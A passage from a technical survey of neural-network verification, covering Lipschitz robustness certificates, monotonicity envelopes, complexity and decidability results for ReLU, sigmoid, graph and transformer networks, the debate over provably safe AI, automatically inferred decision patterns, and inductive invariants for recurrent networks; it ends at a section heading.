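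Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that finding a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so tools for larger networks compute upper bounds. LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, solves a convex optimisation problem that covers the layers together. It usually gives tighter bounds than multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of the individual layers, but it requires a lot of computation for large networks.

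A Lipschitz constant also gives a robustness certificate. In the example network, the smallest Lipschitz constant of the margin y1 − y2 is 2 when we measure distance by the larger coordinate change. The margin at (1, −1) is 2, so an input change of less than 1 cannot make it negative, and this radius is the best possible. The layer-by-layer product gives a constant of 5.6, which proves robustness only up to a radius of about 0.36.

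Global robustness, as the table states it, fails for almost every useful classifier. If a network assigns some inputs to class 1 and others to class 2, inputs just on either side of the boundary between them have different classes. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore discuss confidence-based robustness, which allows a change of class only near the boundary. For the example network, the Lipschitz constant implies such a property on the whole plane. If y1 and y2 differ by more than 2r, no input change of r or less alters the class. For a network with a large constant, the same kind of guarantee may cover only a few very confident predictions.

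### Symmetry

Some symmetries follow from the architecture. The example network has no biases, and ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for every c ≥ 0, so multiplying the input by c multiplies every neuron's value by c. Scaling an input by a positive number therefore doesn't change the predicted class. This holds for any ReLU network without biases, regardless of its size or training.

Certifying a symmetry that a network has only learned, such as giving the same answer for an image and its mirror image, requires comparing two runs of the network. Designers who know the symmetry beforehand can build it in instead. In Belle and colleagues' report, Hongseok Yang describes SymSATNet, a trainable constraint solver that learns the rules of puzzles such as Sudoku from examples. SymSATNet restricts its parameters so that every allowed setting respects given symmetries of the rules, which leaves far fewer parameters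 to learn. Yang and his co-workers also developed a method that discovers the symmetries automatically from examples.

### Enforcing monotonicity

When a network lacks a property that it should have, proving this does not repair it. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, give a method that imposes monotonicity on any trained ReLU network. They leave the network f unchanged and replace its predictions with those of a new function, the upper envelope:

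```
F(x) = the largest f(x′) such that x′ is no larger than x in the
       monotonic features and equal to x in all other features
```

Suppose we want y1 to rise with x1 in the example network, with x1 between −2 and 3. The network gives y1 = 0 at (−1, 1) but −0.1 at (0, 1), so the envelope returns 0 at (0, 1). It also returns 0 at (1, 1), where the network gives −0.2. A lower envelope instead takes the smallest output at or above x, so it returns −0.2 at both (0, 1) and (1, 1).

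F is monotonic because if we raise a monotonic feature, every x′ that was available before is still available, and there may be new ones. The largest value of f over the available x′ therefore cannot decrease.

With several monotonic features, the search has to vary them together. Suppose f is 1 when two features are both 0, and is 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A search along one feature at a time returns 1 at (1, 0), because it reaches (0, 0), but returns 0 at (1, 1), because f is 0 at both (0, 1) and (1, 0). The result would fall from 1 to 0 as the second feature rises. A joint search from (1, 1) also includes (0, 0) and returns 1.

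Sivaraman and colleagues compute the envelope for each prediction rather than in advance, using a solver to find the largest output in the allowed region. This is much easier than checking whether f is monotonic everywhere, because one of the two inputs is fixed. On a data set about cars' fuel consumption, it added a few seconds to each prediction, while a search over all pairs of inputs took 48 minutes for a single feature. Prediction time grew with the size of the model.

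The networks needed the correction because up to half of the points in the fuel data, and up to 98% in the other data sets, had a counterexample. The researchers also tried retraining the networks on counterexamples. For each training point, they found the worst violations above and below it, and in regression tasks they labelled all three points with the average of their predictions. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

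| Data and monotonic features | Original | Envelope | Retrained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use: weight and displacement | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.86 | 8.89 |
| House prices: crime rate | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |

Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between test splits, which was about 2 to 3. The envelope at least did not make predictions noticeably worse. Retraining removed 62% of the test counterexamples on average but did not guarantee monotonicity, so only the columns with an envelope describe models that are certain to be monotonic. That guarantee holds only when the network is deployed with the solver.

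Retraining can target many other properties. Flinkow and colleagues turn a rule of the form "P(x) implies Q(f(x))" into a penalty. During training, they search the region P for the input whose output violates Q most and add its penalty to the usual loss. But as Belle and colleagues point out, training then minimises a mixture of prediction errors and violations, so the trained network may still violate the rule, and a verifier has to check it.

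### Average performance

To certify an average, a verifier has to measure how much of the distribution satisfies a condition. If inputs to the example network are uniformly distributed on the square from −1 to 1, we can bound the probability that it predicts class 1 by cutting the square into quarters. Apart from the edges, every input in the lower right quarter belongs to class 1, and no input in the upper left quarter does, so the probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Splitting the other two quarters further brings the bounds closer to the true value, 3/7.

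*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* develops this idea into an algorithm. It works best when the network has few inputs and their distribution has a simple formula. Nobody has such a formula for the photographs a car's camera will take, so claims about accuracy on photographs usually depend on samples. For some small networks, researchers can also prove average accuracy by understanding how the network computes its answer.

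### ReLU networks and NP-completeness

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a linear property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a violation can be verified from a list of which neurons are on. Fixing which neurons are on makes the network linear, so a linear program can check for the violation in polynomial time.

To see why the problem is also NP-hard, we can encode a logic puzzle as a network. In the satisfiability problem, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Let the inputs a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, and compute

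```
clause:        1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))
test for a:    a − ReLU(2a − 1)
```

The test gives 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the clause output is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether some input makes every test 0 and every clause 1 could also solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

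The result concerns the worst case over all networks and assumes exact arithmetic with rational weights. Trained networks can be much easier to verify. Rounding does not necessarily help, because the problem is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than with exact arithmetic, for networks with low-precision integer arithmetic and properties about individual bits. Isac and colleagues mention the PSPACE-hardness result and some restricted kinds of ReLU network that a verifier can handle in polynomial time.

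### Sigmoid networks and an open problem

Some networks use a smooth activation function, either the sigmoid exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1) or tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid. These networks do not divide into finitely many linear cases, and no known algorithm settles every query about them.

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and quantifiers. In the 1950s he asked whether this remains true if statements may also use the exponential function, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

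If the answer to Tarski's question is yes, the verification problem is decidable, because we can translate a network into Tarski's language by replacing each equation y = sigmoid(x) with (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x). Isac and colleagues also prove a converse. If an algorithm could verify every network that uses any mix of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), the answer to Tarski's question would be yes.

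For the converse, they have to express multiplication and exponentials with activation functions, sums and fixed weights. The main step is an identity that holds for x between 0 and 1:

```
ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)
```

For x = 0.5, the right side is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, which is ln(0.5). A query can express the inverse sigmoid of x with a variable whose sigmoid must equal x. With logarithms, multiplication can be expressed as addition, because ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b). Isac and colleagues then use a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie to reduce Tarski's question to statements of this kind.

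The proof of the converse needs NLReLU, so someone could conceivably find a complete algorithm for ordinary sigmoid networks without settling Tarski's question. *Verisig* (2018) already proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights.

We can remove the difficulty by allowing a small tolerance and asking whether an output can reach −ε, for some fixed ε > 0, instead of 0. This version is NP-complete, like the exact problem for ReLU networks. Proving a property that holds with some margin doesn't require an exact answer, and linear bounds can already prove many such properties.

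### Inputs of unbounded size

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. Graph networks and transformers accept inputs of any size, and for some of them no complete verification algorithm can exist.

A graph network stores a vector at each node of a graph, such as each atom of a molecule. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors and passes the sum and its own vector through a small ReLU network. A graph classifier then adds the vectors of all nodes and computes one answer for the whole graph. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some graph gives such a classifier a specified output. The result holds when graphs can be arbitrarily large, nodes can have enough neighbours and vectors can carry enough information.

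Sälzer and Lange use Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. An instance is a list of pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (ba, a). A solution is a sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, in which the first words joined together equal the second words joined together. Here the first pair followed by the second is a solution, because a + ba and ab + a both spell "aba". They write a proposed solution as a graph and build a network in which each node checks its own neighbourhood. The network outputs 0 only if every check succeeds. An algorithm that decides whether the network can output 0 would therefore solve Post's problem.

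The problem becomes decidable for networks that classify a single node if the number of neighbours per node is limited. With two layers, a node's classification depends only on nodes at most two steps away. If each node has at most three neighbours, there are at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 such nodes, including the node itself. A verifier can list all possible neighbourhoods and treat each one as an ordinary ReLU problem. For graph classifiers, limiting the size of the whole graph also makes the problem decidable.

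In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts will accept any text. This is undecidable for a theoretical class of transformers in which attention selects only the positions with the highest score. The proof encodes the problem of filling a grid of unlimited size with square tiles whose edges must match. The text lists the tiles, attention looks up the neighbours of each tile, and the transformer accepts only if all edges match.

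| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length | undecidable |
| Length at most n, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| Length at most n, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits per value | decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

Complexity is measured against the length of the query, so it depends on how we write n. A limit of 1,000,000 takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short binary query can refer to a very long text. NEXPTIME-hardness is also a stronger obstacle than NP-hardness, because it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming an unproved claim such as P ≠ NP.

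Deployed language models have a maximum input length and store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so questions about a single run are decidable for them. This doesn't help much in practice, because with 50,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words) there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens to check. Undecidability only rules out an algorithm that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every query in the class. Sälzer and colleagues note that incomplete methods remain possible, and such a method may still prove a particular property of a particular transformer.

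### Properties without a formal statement

Complexity results assume that someone has already written the property down. Belle and colleagues give the example of a car that should always stop when facing a human. "The car stops" is a condition on the controller's output, but nobody can write "facing a human" as a condition on the camera's pixels.

One substitute is a second network that detects pedestrians. "Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the controller brakes" is a formal property of two networks, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it. But the proof does not cover pedestrians that the detector misses. Another is a program that draws street scenes. We can then prove that the car brakes for every pedestrian the program can draw, but real streets contain people and lighting that the program cannot produce.

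"The answer is honest" is even harder to formalize. An honest answer agrees with what the speaker believes, so a formal version needs a definition of what a language model believes. Suppose researchers find a direction in a hidden layer that seems to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They could then try to prove that the model answers "yes" whenever the hidden vector lies on the "true" side. This would be a precise theorem about a hidden vector and an output, but it would not show that the direction represents belief, which is an empirical question.

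### Can proofs support claims about AI safety?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank options for each of these three parts, so a guarantee can be weaker than a full proof, such as a bound on the probability of harm.

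Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Proving that a system will not help to cause a pandemic, for example, would require detailed measurements of the current state of the world and a model of biology and human behaviour far more accurate than any that exists. Even with a good proof about a machine, people would have to keep inspecting the machine, since someone could alter the hardware.

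Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, and they want the model to include its own uncertainty. A conservative model can allow for more outcomes than will occur, just as interval bounds allow for more neuron values than will occur. Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, favour starting with software and secure hardware, where accurate models already exist.

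The limits on verifying networks do not refute the proposal, because the proof need not be about the network. A large model could write a small control program and a proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker could reject the program if the proof fails. Undecidable questions about transformers would then not matter. The approach would still need a specification and a world model, and Dickson's objection applies to these however good the prover is.

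Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple was appointed to direct. Automatic proof has also improved, although systems such as LemmaNet still fail on most conditions from large programs. Better provers make the third part of the proposal more plausible, especially for software that people can specify, but they do not show that a model of a city or an epidemic is accurate enough for a proof about it to be useful.

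## Which lemmas about trained networks have been found automatically?

Most lemmas that programs have found about trained networks have the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network predicts this class". Programs find them by property inference, the closest existing counterpart of theory exploration. A theory exploration program invents whole statements, whereas in property inference a person fixes the postcondition, usually a predicted class, and the program looks for a precondition that guarantees it. *Using Counterexample Generation and Theory Exploration to Suggest Missing Hypotheses* (2023) similarly uses theory exploration to suggest conditions missing from a theorem.

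### Decision patterns

A decision pattern requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. In the example network, the pattern "v11 on, v12 off" describes the inputs with x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. On these inputs v12 and v22 are zero and y1 − y2 equals x1 − x2, so the pattern implies y1 > y2.

The inputs that satisfy this pattern form a wedge between the lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2. The wedge is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Gopinath and colleagues proved that the inputs satisfying any closed pattern form a convex set. A pattern is closed if, whenever it fixes the state of a neuron, it also fixes the states of all neurons that feed into that neuron.

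The proof goes layer by layer. Fixing the state of a first-layer neuron imposes a linear inequality on the inputs. Once a pattern fixes every state in the first layer, each neuron there outputs either zero or a linear function of the inputs. The input to a second-layer neuron is then also linear, so fixing its state adds another linear inequality. The same holds for later layers. A closed pattern therefore amounts to a list of linear inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy them form a convex region.

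A pattern on a single later layer doesn't fix the states of the earlier neurons. The inputs that satisfy it form one convex piece for each combination of those states, and the union of the pieces may not be convex. For example, the pattern "v21 off", which implies y1 ≤ y2, holds at (−1, −1) and (7, 3) but not at their midpoint (3, 1), where v21 is 0.2.

Single-layer patterns often cover more inputs. If v21 is on, then 0.5·v11 is greater than 0.2·v12, which forces v22 to be off, so y1 > y2. This condition covers every input in class 1, which is 3/7 of the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, while the pattern "v11 on, v12 off" covers only 1/4. Gopinath and colleagues call the amount of data that satisfies a pattern its support.

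### Starting from one input

Their first algorithm takes a single input and records whether each neuron is on or off. For the input (1, −1), it records "v11 on, v12 off, v21 on, v22 off". It then drops the conditions on one whole layer at a time, starting with the last, and after each step uses the verifier Reluplex to check whether the remaining pattern still guarantees the same output class.

In the example, the claim still holds after the program frees the second layer. If the program also frees the first, no condition remains and the claim fails, so it restores the first layer and tries its neurons one at a time. Dropping "v12 off" allows the counterexample (4, 3), and dropping "v11 on" allows (−1, 0), where both outputs are zero. Neither condition can be dropped, so the resulting pattern, "v11 on, v12 off", is minimal. The pattern "v21 on" is also minimal and covers more inputs, but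 the algorithm misses it because it frees the later layers first.

Gopinath and colleagues applied this algorithm to a network with ten layers of ten neurons. The network came with Reluplex and classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Half of the 22 patterns they list covered fewer than 20 images each. The most images covered by any listed pattern was 3,904. One pattern fixed all 100 neurons and covered a single image.

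### Learning patterns from many inputs

The second algorithm needs far fewer calls to a verifier:

```
run the network on a set of inputs
record the neurons of one layer, and whether each output satisfies the postcondition
fit a decision tree that predicts the postcondition from the neurons
keep the paths that lead only to inputs satisfying the postcondition
rank these paths by support
try to prove the best one, and shrink its region if the proof fails
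```

A tree for the first layer of the example network might split the five inputs in the table of outputs by v11 and then by v12. The path "v11 on, v12 off" leads to (1, −1) and (0, −1), which are both in class 1, so the program conjectures the lemma proved above. A tree that splits by v12 first stops at "v12 off", because the same two inputs are the only ones with v12 off. The program then conjectures that every input with v12 off is in class 1, which fits all five inputs but is false for (−1, 0).

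An unproved pattern can still be useful. On a larger MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues skipped the remaining layers whenever an input matched a pattern that had been at least 98% accurate on validation data. This cut the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) automates the method, using Marabou for the proofs. It can also learn thresholds on neuron values instead of on/off states. The table shows three of its rules for a small MNIST network. Precision is the share of matching images for which the prediction is right, and recall is the share of the relevant images that match the rule.

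| What the rule predicts | Conditions | Supporting training images | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correctly classified 2 | 15 on/off states | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| a correctly classified 5 | 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| a classification error | 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The solver Marabou can prove only part of what these rules predict. It checks that the network outputs 5, but not that the image really shows a 5, because that is not a fact about the network. It finished the proof for the rule about 5 in 15 seconds. In a 20-minute attempt at the rule about 2, it ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

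The proof about 5 is probably less impressive than it looks. The rule concerns the last layer, whose ten neurons presumably give the scores for the ten digits. If so, the rule already requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for all other digits except 9 to be below that, which leaves only the comparison between 5 and 9 to prove. The 2019 paper warned that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting for this kind of reason.

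The proof also covers fewer inputs than the rule. Prophecy first collects the supporting images and finds the smallest and largest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer. Marabou then considers only inputs within these ranges. If the proof fails, Prophecy fixes the layer's neurons at the values they have for one supporting image. If that fails too, it fixes the pixels as well. The only claim left to prove is that the network gives this one image the class it has already given it. Prophecy can therefore always finish with a proof, but the proof may cover only that image. A report that Prophecy "proved" a rule means little unless it also describes which inputs the proof covers.

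Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They had CLIP classify pictures of cars and trucks and looked for rules that predict whether its classification is correct. Each image produced 263,168 neuron values, but they used only 497 of the data set's 5,173 images to find and test the rules. With so many neurons and so few images, some neurons will separate the correctly classified training images from the misclassified ones by chance.

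The results suggest that this happened. The rule for correct classifications was right on every training image it matched, but its test precision was 66.99%. The published percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly classified images and 49 errors, so picking images at random would give a precision of about 67%. The rule for errors had a test precision of 36.36%, against 33% for random picks. These figures give little support for Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential. They report no proof for either rule.

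### Patterns that shorten a proof

A decision pattern σ can serve as a lemma, as associativity did in the proof about reversing joined lists. To prove that P implies Q, a verifier can prove separately that P implies σ and that σ implies Q. The first proof needs only the layers up to σ, and the verifier can reuse the second for other properties with the same postcondition.

Gopinath and colleagues searched one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a neuron pattern that would imply the postcondition that the network advises "clear of conflict". Their program found a candidate in the fifth layer that covered about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs. To prove the implication, they had to strengthen the pattern until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

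For one property, this reduced the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. A second property had timed out after 12 hours. No single pattern covered its whole input region, so the region was split into parts using closed patterns taken from the data, and the longest of the parallel checks took 2 hours and 10 minutes. A third property went from 5 hours to at most about an hour and a half per check. Many checks ran in parallel for the last two properties, so the total computing time was longer than these figures. The comparison is with Reluplex. Today's best verifiers solve all of the competition's ACAS Xu queries, so they may gain less from such patterns.

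The program also proved 3,600 closed patterns that extend the fifth-layer pattern to the earlier layers. Each proof took about a minute. Together, the patterns covered 5,532 of the roughly 109,000 inputs, or about 5%.

Some of the findings are statements a pilot could understand. For example, for one particular distance, bearing and heading of the intruder, the network outputs "clear of conflict" regardless of either aircraft's speed. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and said it was new to them.

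### Activation patterns as specifications

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for one pattern per class, which can include neurons from any layer. Their program runs the network on every training image of a class, such as the digit 1. If a neuron has the same state for at least 99% of these images, the pattern requires that state. Lowering the threshold adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images satisfy it. The table shows how many MNIST test images satisfied the pattern for the digit 1.

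| Threshold | Images of 1 (out of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that satisfies the 99% pattern as a 1. The lemma covers 84% of the test images of that digit, which the program had not used to find the pattern. Local robustness proofs around the training images would cover none of these test images at a radius of 0.05, the largest in the 2021 verification competition, because any two MNIST images of the same digit are further apart than that. Marabou and some simpler checks also established that no input can satisfy the 99% patterns of two different digits.

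Geng and colleagues suggest that such a pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit. But the pattern covers only some of the images that this network classifies as a 1. It leaves out 16% of the real images of the digit, and the lemma also holds for any meaningless image that satisfies the pattern.

They also combined patterns with local robustness. They took seven MNIST images for which attackers could change the prediction with a small perturbation, and considered only nearby inputs that satisfy the pattern for the image's class. With this extra precondition, Marabou proved the network robust around six of the seven images, up to a radius of 0.3. The precondition excludes the attackers' images, but the network still misclassifies them. However, a user can check whether a new input satisfies the pattern by running the network, and treat the prediction as unverified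 if the input does not.

The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 0.12, Marabou proved three of seven cases, using the stricter 90% patterns and ruling out only one wrong class for each image.

### Making the patterns smaller

A pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to remove unnecessary neurons from a pattern.

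The simplest, Coarsen, tries removing each neuron from the pattern in turn and leaves it out if Marabou can still prove the lemma. The result depends on the order. Suppose it starts with "v11 on, v12 off, v21 on, v22 off" in the example network. If it tries removing the first layer's neurons first, it ends with "v21 on", which covers all of class 1. If it starts with the second layer's neurons, it ends with "v11 on, v12 off", as the 2019 algorithm did. Both patterns are minimal, but "v21 on" covers 3/7 of the square and the other covers only 1/4.

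StochCoarsen removes neurons from the pattern in random groups, so it calls the verifier less often. OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. If an adversarial example differs from the pattern on some neurons, at least one of those neurons has to stay in the pattern, because without them the pattern would include the misclassified input. OptAdvPrune keeps all the neurons on which any adversarial example differs from the pattern, then calls the verifier to check the result.

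The table gives the results for the digit 0, on a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to Marabou | Test images of 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 99% pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

Coarsen's pattern covers almost every test image of 0, a large gain even over the higher starting figure of 79% that the 2022 paper reported. The pattern may not be truly minimal, because Coarsen keeps a neuron whenever Marabou fails to decide within five minutes. It also has 480 conditions, far too many for a person to read.

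Geng and colleagues estimate that Coarsen enlarged the region of inputs for the digit 0 by a factor of about 10⁸. They measure this with a box with one side for each of the 784 pixels. Making every side 2.4% longer would multiply the box's volume by 10⁸, so the test coverage is a better measure of the gain.

They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, using the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. No verifier could prove anything about these patterns. Each pattern covered about 40% of the training images of its class, and the patterns rejected every adversarial example that two standard attacks produced from those images. However, these attacks tried only to change the predicted class. An attacker who knew about the patterns could search for a misclassified image that also satisfies the right pattern, and only a proof could rule out such an image.

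### Relations between inputs and symmetries

Testers of scientific software often use metamorphic relations, which describe how the output should change when the input changes. For example, a tester can use sin(−x) = −sin(x) to check a sine function without knowing any correct values. In 2014, Jie Zhang and colleagues described a program that searches for such relations in numerical functions by fitting polynomials to test results. The program tests its conjectures but does not prove them.

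For neural networks, people have usually chosen the relations by hand. DeepTest, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds rain, fog or blur to road images and checks whether a driving network's steering angle stays about the same. It found thousands of violations, but it did not infer the relation or prove it for any network.

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, looks for symmetries automatically to help recover a formula from data. It first trains a network on the data so that it can estimate the output at points with no measurements. It then checks, for example, whether adding the same number to two inputs leaves the network's output almost unchanged. If so, it conjectures that the formula depends on those inputs only through their difference, and replaces them with that difference.

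AI Feynman's approach is close to theory exploration, because the program conjectures a general law from tests and uses it to simplify the rest of the search. But the law is about the unknown formula, and the network satisfies it only approximately. AI Feynman proves nothing about the network. A verifier could in principle prove an approximate version of the law for a small ReLU network by comparing two runs whose inputs differ by a shift.

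Yang and his co-workers' method for solving puzzles also discovers symmetries. A symmetry built into the solver needs no separate proof after training, but it may be the wrong symmetry for the puzzle.

### Statements written by language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what kind of text activates each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They tested each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity on other texts from the description alone, then comparing the predictions with the real values. About a thousand descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but most scored much lower.

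These descriptions are systematically tested conjectures about a trained network. Nobody could prove them as they stand, because a phrase such as "references to films" has no formal definition. A description that scores high on the test may also fail on other texts.

Language models can write formal statements about ordinary programs. In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to write preconditions and postconditions for small C programs, some with deliberate bugs. The model almost always detected the bugs and described what the program should do instead. When the researchers added test results to the prompt, it wrote fewer but more relevant conditions.

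This success probably depends on clues that a trained network lacks. A faulty binary search still resembles a binary search, and a language model has been trained on many correct ones. A matrix of weights has no function names or comments, and nothing in it resembles a textbook algorithm. A language model could still draft requirements from a description of the network's task, but they would come from the description and not from the network, so a verifier would have to check whether the network meets them.

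### Theory exploration on a trained network

Nobody seems to have published a run of QuickSpec or a similar program on a trained network, although a small study could easily have escaped notice.

QuickSpec could find something in the example network. If the signature contained the outputs y1 and y2, negation and ReLU, random tests would support these two laws:

```
y2(a, b)  = −y1(a, b)
y1(a, −a) = ReLU(a)
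```

Both laws are true. The first follows from the output layer. For the second, setting x1 = a and x2 = −a gives v11 = ReLU(2a) and v12 = 0, so v21 = ReLU(a) and v22 = 0. Neither law involves a hidden neuron, and the second gives the network's exact output for every input on the line x2 = −x1.

The second law, however, depends on the network's weights being round numbers. If the trained weight of x1 in v11 were 1.003 instead of 1, the output on this line would be 1.0015·ReLU(a), and QuickSpec would reject the law after the first test with a positive a. The inequality y1 > y2 would still hold for every positive a. Claims about the predicted class usually remain true when the weights differ this slightly, so they are easier than equations to find and prove for a trained network.

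## Where does proof by induction work for neural networks?

Induction works over the layers of a network, the elements of a sequence that a recurrent network reads, and the repeated actions of a controller on the same machine. If a proof depends on the trained weights, it uses them only in a lemma about a single step, which a verifier can prove without induction. Structural induction does not work over all of a network's input vectors, because it needs values that constructors build in finitely many steps, and no constructors build every input vector.

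### Layers

Bound propagation goes through a network one layer at a time, so we can prove by induction that its bounds are correct. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe each interval by its centre and radius. For a layer with weight matrix W and biases b, the rule is then

```
centre of the weighted sums = W·c + b
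radius of the weighted sums = |W|·r
```

Here c and r are the vectors of centres and radii of the layer's inputs, and |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For the square of radius 0.1 around (1, −1), the input of v11 in the example network has centre 1 + 1 = 2 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the same interval as before, [1.8, 2.2].

Induction on the number of layers shows that, for any list of layers and any starting box, the computed box contains the network's output for every input in the starting box. With no layers, the output is the input and the two boxes are the same. If the claim holds for some list of layers and we add one more layer at the end, the vector z that enters the new layer lies in the box computed so far, with centre c and radius r. The weighted sums W·z + b differ from W·c + b by W·(z − c), which is at most |W|·r in size, so they lie between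 l = W·c + b − |W|·r and u = W·c + b + |W|·r. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its outputs lie between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), which are the bounds of the new computed box. The claim therefore holds for the longer list.

This theorem holds for ReLU networks of every depth and width, even those with random weights, so it gives no information specific to any one network. To learn that y1 is at least 0.86 on the square of radius 0.1, we had to calculate with the actual weights.

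General theorems of this kind are most useful for checking the verifiers themselves. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a program that computes Lipschitz bounds from a network's weights and uses them to certify individual predictions. A machine-checked proof shows that the program is sound for dense ReLU networks with any weights. Other projects, such as TorchLean for Lean, are building the foundations for such proofs inside proof assistants.

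A proof about one network can also go through the layers in stages. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* introduces CoVeNN, which computes intermediate assumptions and gives an existing verifier a sequence of smaller problems, mainly to save memory. But each layer has its own weights, so each stage needs its own proof. Induction saves more work when every step uses the same weights.

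### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network does use the same weights at every step. It reads a sequence, such as the sounds in a recording, and keeps a memory of what it has read. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use an example with a single memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step, the network reads a number x and computes

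```
v  = ReLU(m + x)      the output at this step
m := v                the memory for the next step
```

The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3. We want to prove that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

The older method, unrolling, joins five copies of the network into one ordinary network with five inputs and passes it to a verifier. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of steps, which can reach hundreds in real sequences, and the number of on/off combinations can grow exponentially.

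Jacoby and colleagues instead look for an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the condition m ≤ 3(t − 1) at step t works. At t = 1, the memory and 3(t − 1) are both 0. If the condition holds at step t, the output is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. This output becomes the memory at step t + 1, so the condition holds there too. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, which keeps it at or below 15, and so below 16, through the fifth step.

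A verifier for ordinary networks can do both parts of this proof. The method replaces the memory with an extra input m and adds another input t for the time. It then asks the verifier two questions about this one-step network:

```
assume:         −3 ≤ x ≤ 3,   1 ≤ t ≤ 5,   m ≤ 3(t − 1)
invariant:      can v be greater than 3t?
property:       can v be 16 or more?
```

If both answers are no, the property holds. Since m replaces the memory, the network grows by only one neuron, the time input t, however long the sequence is. But the assumptions may allow memory values that the real network never reaches, so a violation found by the verifier may be spurious.

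### Finding the invariant from a template

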